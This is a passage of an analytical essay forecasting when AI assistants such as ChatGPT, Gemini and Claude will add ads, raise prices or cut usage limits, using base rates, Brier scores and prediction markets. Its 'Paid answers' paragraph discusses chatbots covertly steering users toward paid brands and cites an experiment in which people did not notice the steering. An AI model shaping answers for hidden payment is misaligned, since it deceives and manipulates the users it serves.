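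In November 2026 a court allowed claims over Claude Max usage to proceed. The ruling doesn't decide whether Anthropic misled anyone, but a trial or settlement could reveal how much usage subscribers actually received. That would be far better evidence than complaints on social media.

Google has made its free limits harder to track. It used to tell free Gemini users that they had five prompts a day with its best model. After releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it promised only "basic access" with limits that could change often, which makes any later cut almost impossible to date. After the release, it also cut free images from its newest image tool to two a day, down from three.

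X stopped free users from making images with Grok in January 2026, after people had used it to create sexualised pictures of real women and children. Paying subscribers could still use the tool at first. This gave people a reason to subscribe, but X seems to have made the change because of the scandal.

### Where free use improved

Free users have a better assistant today than they had in 2022. Until May 2024, ChatGPT's free version ran on an older model and couldn't browse the web or read files. OpenAI then gave free users GPT-4o and both of those features, with limits. In April 2025 it gave them a lighter version of deep research, a feature that only people paying $200 a month could use when it launched that February.

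Other companies also expanded what users get for free. Microsoft removed the limits on Copilot's voice and reasoning features for free users in February 2025. In October 2025, Perplexity made its Comet web browser free, after offering it only to subscribers on the $200 plan. Anthropic gave free Claude users file creation and connections to other apps in February 2026, a week after its pledge on ads. Competition for users probably explains many of these changes, along with the cost of running a given model, which often falls sharply within a year.

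OpenAI argues that ads let it offer more free use, which may be right, but its evidence doesn't yet show it. Free users who consider turning ads off see a message in ChatGPT that ads allow more access and that the ad-free version has lower limits. If OpenAI raised the limits for people who accept ads, those people got something in return. If it kept their limits the same and lowered the limits for people who refused ads, no free user gained messages, and those who refused lost both messages and tools. The settings menu would look the same in both cases, so OpenAI would need to publish the limits from before and after 9 February 2026 to show which one happened.

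## Forecasting what AI assistants do next

ChatGPT's first ad has a firm date, so it can test whether the platforms' histories would have been any use to a forecaster.

### What the histories would have predicted for ChatGPT

A forecaster on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT opened, could have used sixteen of the seventeen services in the survival curve, because Threads didn't exist yet. WhatsApp and Discord had no ads at the time, so both would have been censored cases. A curve built from what people knew that day gives these chances for a new service.

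| Time since launch | Date for ChatGPT | Chance of a first ad by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | November 2023 | 19% |
| 2 years | November 2024 | 31% |
| 3 years | November 2025 | 31% |
| 3.2 years | 9 February 2026, when the ads arrived | 44% |
| 3.6 years | July 2026 | 50% |
| 5 years | November 2027 | 64% |

ChatGPT's first ads came 38 months after launch, five months before the curve's midpoint. That is close, but even with all seventeen services, the midpoint's 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 8.2 years, so a first ad at any time from mid-2024 to early 2031 would have looked like a fair match. A forecaster at launch would also have had to guess that ChatGPT would pass 100 million users, which it had to do to belong in the class, though that became clear within two months.

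A stricter test scores a forecast for each year. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. For a service still without ads, the 2022 curve gives a 19% chance of getting them in the first year, 15% in the second, 0% in the third and 36% in the fourth. ChatGPT got ads in its fourth year, so the curve's average score is 0.12. Forecasting 50% every year would have scored 0.25, as would forecasting 0% every year. The curve's 0% for the third year happened to be right, but it was reckless because it relied only on the fact that no platform in the data got its first ad in its third year.

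Simon argues in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that ads were predictable. He notes that Google's founders distrusted advertising and that Reed Hastings of Netflix called it "exploitation" in 2020, two years before Netflix began selling it. But Simon wrote after OpenAI had started selling ads, and his examples are all companies that changed their minds. On the 2022 curve, more than a third of services had no ads after five years, so "always" is too strong.

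### Where the other assistants stand

Three of the assistants without ads have known opening dates, so they are censored cases. The table shows what the full curve implies for platforms of the same age.

| Assistant | Years without ads | Platforms still without ads at that age | Chance of a first ad in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 3.7 | 47% | 13% (1 of 8) |
| Claude | 3.4 | 53% | 22% (2 of 9) |
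| Meta AI | 3.2 | 53% | 22% (2 of 9) |

The last column gives Claude a higher chance of getting ads than Gemini, which is plainly wrong. This happens because Gemini is a few months older and has already passed the age at which Pinterest started showing ads. Using the smoothed hazard of 0.19 a year gives all three an 18% chance, which is more sensible but still based only on age.

As a group, the assistants that aren't part of a search engine look much like the older platforms. Of the five (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI), two introduced ads, at 1.9 and 3.2 years after launch, and the other three have none so far. The estimated share still without ads at 3.2 years is 60%, against 53% for the older platforms. Adding Copilot and Google's two AI search products lowers the 60% to 38%, so the result depends heavily on whether those products are included.

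### Forecasts that other people made

On Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events, one market was on whether ChatGPT would have ads by 31 March 2026. The price implied a 37% chance on 15 January, according to *OpenAI Ads Possible In Q1, Polymarket Says* (Dalal, 2026). OpenAI announced its ads the next day, when the price implied a 43.5% chance, and began showing them on 9 February. The Brier scores for the two prices are 0.40 and 0.32.

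Those scores look poor, but the base rate would have scored much worse. A 25% chance over a year is only about 6% over the eleven weeks that remained, which scores 0.88. The traders knew OpenAI was losing money and had been hiring for an ad business. News like that helps a forecast far more than a base rate does when the deadline is weeks away.

The market was also thin. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, shows 110 traders and $17,000 of bets on a related question with a deadline of 31 January. The question's rules counted a release limited to one region or group of users but not an announcement or a private test. The ads launched nine days after the deadline.

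In June 2026, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a play-money market on Manifold, put the probability of ads in ChatGPT at 98%. The ads had already been running for four months, so that figure doesn't show forecasting skill. The market also put the probability of a share listing in 2026 at 94% for Anthropic and 78% for OpenAI. Its creator plans to settle every question around 1 January 2027.

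Press reports can also be checked against what happened. In December 2025, Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in the Gemini app in 2026. eWeek's *Google Calls Gemini Ad Rumors ‘Inaccurate’ After Report Sparks Concerns* (2025) says Google called this inaccurate. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Google had not launched the ads, so its denial has so far proved more accurate than the report.

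FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lists OpenAI's own ad revenue targets as $2.5 billion in 2026, $25 billion in 2028 and about $100 billion in 2030. OpenAI's finance chief said in early December that ads were running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the $3 billion pace lasts through December, which is a generous assumption, 2026 ad revenue would total roughly $0.8 billion. That is about a third of the $2.5 billion target, but not far below the $1 billion in the documents that leaked in 2025.

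FutureSearch also estimated what share of OpenAI's revenue will come from ads in August 2028. Its median is 8%, with an 80% range of 3% to 23%. The range extends further above the median than below it because OpenAI might report ChatGPT's revenue separately, which would leave business customers out of the total and roughly double the share.

The estimate started from ads making up 2% to 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue in August 2026. By late November, ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year out of about $50 billion, or 4%. To reach 8% of the $100–130 billion that FutureSearch expects for 2028, it would have to grow four- or fivefold in 21 months. Since it doubled in the three months before the holidays, a median of about 10% now seems fairer. The Cyber Monday figure shouldn't raise the median much further, because advertisers always spend more that week.

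### How assistants differ from older platforms

The high cost of each answer should lead AI companies to start charging sooner. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while its adjusted losses grew (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Revenue then stalled, and the following quarter's revenue was running nearly 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

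Income from subscriptions and businesses may delay ads, and this should matter most for Anthropic. It didn't prevent ads at OpenAI, where FutureSearch estimates that over half of revenue comes from business customers and developers, who see no ads. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that sales to businesses had more than doubled between July and late September, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. Mills (2026) later corrected the revenue figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, so the doubling may be overstated as well.

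Assistants have weak network effects, because nobody needs their friends to use the same one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Claude rose from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January 2026 to first within weeks, after Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. Many of the people who downloaded it may have kept ChatGPT as well, so the ranking reflects how easy it is to try a rival but doesn't measure how many people left. Easy switching should delay companies from charging in ways that make their assistants worse.

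An AI assistant becomes harder to replace as it remembers more about someone's projects, family and tastes. As in the economists' two-year example, that could lead companies to offer more generous terms now and charge more later.

Competition from strong rivals should also delay charging. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year to pass 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI paused its ad work in December 2025 when Gemini pulled ahead. This pressure would weaken if Google started showing ads too.

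Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a company can charge for access. A new firm can offer one without paying to train it, but it must still pay for the computing behind each answer, so it has its own reason to charge or show ads. These models probably restrain subscription prices more than advertising.

The prospect of a stock-market listing seems to have hastened ads at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) tied the decision partly to a possible listing. A listing may instead keep Anthropic from selling ads for a while, since the company has just told investors that it has no plan to do so.

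Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so a forecaster should stay fairly close to the base rate unless a company has taken a visible step, such as hiring people to build an ad system.

### Eight forecasts for the end of 2027

The events that have not yet happened need separate forecasts because they have different reference classes. Two of them, paid influence on answers and changes to paid plans, are each split into two questions. Each range is a judgement based on the base rate for its reference class, adjusted for the differences described above.

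| Event by 31 December 2027 | Closest reference class | Estimate | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ad in the Gemini app | Free platforms past their third year: 13–25% a year | 50–75% | An ordinary user in any country sees a paid placement in the app, even in a test |
| First ad in Claude | Services that publicly refused ads: about 5% a year | 3–12% | The same, not counting Anthropic's offers of its own plans |
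| Ads on ChatGPT Plus | Paid plans sold without ads: about 3% a year | 4–12% | A subscriber who hasn't changed plan sees a paid placement |
| Ads from two advertisers with one ChatGPT answer | Search and video services after their first ads | 50–75% | OpenAI's help pages, or repeated screenshots from ordinary accounts |
| Labelled paid links inside the text of ChatGPT's answers | Shopping and search sites that mix paid and unpaid results | 10–25% | The same |
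| Proof that a leading assistant took hidden payment to change answers | Google's ban on paid ranking | 1–3% | A court or regulator's finding, or the company's admission |
| A higher American price for the $20 plan at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Subscription services that had held their price for over 3.5 years: about 16% a year | 25–45% | The company's price page |
| A smaller allowance on one of those plans | The assistants' own record | 85–95% | Published limits for the same model fall and stay lower for a month |

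*Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is advertising for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app, using clues from several messages to match people with products. Google later made the job title less explicit but didn't change the description. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) credits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism with finding the listing and notes that there is no launch date.

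OpenAI was looking for someone to run its ad business in September 2025 and was showing ads five months later. The same delay would put ads in Gemini by the spring of 2027. Google already has advertisers and a working ad system in AI Mode. But the estimate is well short of certain, because Google can also wait, and it has just advertised for a director, so it may be further from launch than OpenAI was.

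**Claude.** WhatsApp, Telegram and Wikipedia all publicly refused ads. Over about 40 combined service-years after reaching Claude's current age, two of them introduced ads, a rate of 5% a year. People remember these three because they held out for so long, so the true rate for companies that publicly refuse ads is probably higher. Netflix and OpenAI both changed their minds within about two years. Simon thinks Anthropic is unlikely to pursue consumer ads as aggressively as its rivals, "at least for now", because it concentrates on businesses.

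**Plans sold without ads.** Netflix, Spotify, YouTube Premium, Prime Video, Disney+ and Apple Music together sold ad-free plans for about 70 service-years. Prime Video put ads into a plan people already had, and Disney+ did much the same by charging subscribers more to avoid ads. Two events in that time is a rate of about 3% a year. The estimate for Plus is a little higher because OpenAI has already added ads to Go for existing subscribers in India. When OpenAI extended ads to Europe in August 2026, it again confined them to the free version and Go (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). OpenAI seems more likely to follow Netflix, by keeping Plus ad-free, raising its price and letting people who object move down to Go, than to put ads into Plus as Prime Video did with its plan.

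**Ad load.** Prime Video doubled its ads within a year and a half, and ChatGPT has already added a second format. FutureSearch states that ads appear with roughly half of American replies. If that's right, OpenAI has little room to put ads in more replies and would be pushed to show more ads in each one. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so the claim is uncertain. A shortage of ad buyers could stop the increase, as it did on Pandora. In late August, ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

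**Paid answers.** Simon describes paid placements ranging from labelled boxes, which OpenAI uses, to sponsored links among the cited sources, to a chatbot that recommends a coffee brand because the brand paid. Many countries ban hidden advertising, and a scandal could cost a company far more than the ads earned. The 1–3% estimate covers only proven cases of hidden payment. In the book experiment, most people did not notice when a chatbot was steering them, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that it isn't happening.

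Of the seven subscription services, only Apple Music and Spotify held their first price for more than three and a half years. They then kept it for about 12 more years between them, which gives the 16% in the table. Any of the three companies could raise a price, but their decisions aren't independent because they watch one another closely.

Cutting the allowance is easier. In November 2026 OpenAI told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 25% faster on the cheaper Sol, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. For the same money, subscribers therefore get 29% less use of Astra and 20% less of Sol. OpenAI said it was correcting a billing mistake, made at launch eight days earlier, that had given subscribers an unintended discount. A company that changes its models every few months will have many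 chances to make less justified cuts.

### Will assistants break the pattern, or speed it up?

The best argument that assistants will not follow the older platforms is that their makers don't need to. Ads soon brought in almost all of Google's revenue, but they bring in about 4% of OpenAI's and none of Anthropic's. Companies that earn most of their money from businesses have less to gain by annoying consumers, and consumers can leave an assistant more easily than they could leave Facebook.

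Ads may also be a worse business for assistants than they were for search. FutureSearch reports that the price of a thousand ad views on ChatGPT has fallen from $60 to between $25 and $45, and that only about 1% of views lead to a click. It also cites an eMarketer forecast that stand-alone chatbots will sell just $5.41 billion of ads in the United States in 2030. Battelle Media points out that Google and Facebook grew while advertisers were moving their budgets online. That move is over, and Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon already take 63% of digital advertising. If OpenAI matched Google's first five years of growth, it would still fall $67 billion short of its fifth-year target.

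The argument that assistants will move faster starts from the same shortfall. OpenAI has promised investors $25 billion in ad revenue in 2028 and is now earning at an annual rate of $2–3 billion. To close that gap, it must show more ads, collect more data to target them, or show them to people who now pay to avoid them. OpenAI also started with online advertising already established, whereas Google and Facebook partly had to invent it. It had a self-service ad tool within three months of its first ad, while Facebook took almost four years.

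The evidence so far favours the faster path for free users and a slower one for people who pay $20 or more. Free users bring in no money except through ads, and OpenAI has spread ads among them more quickly than Google or Facebook did. Paying users bring in much more than ads would, and they can get nearly the same service elsewhere for the same price. Gemini is the best test of this view. If Google keeps ads out of the Gemini app until the end of 2027 and this draws users from ChatGPT, competition restrains even free services more than the platforms' histories suggest.
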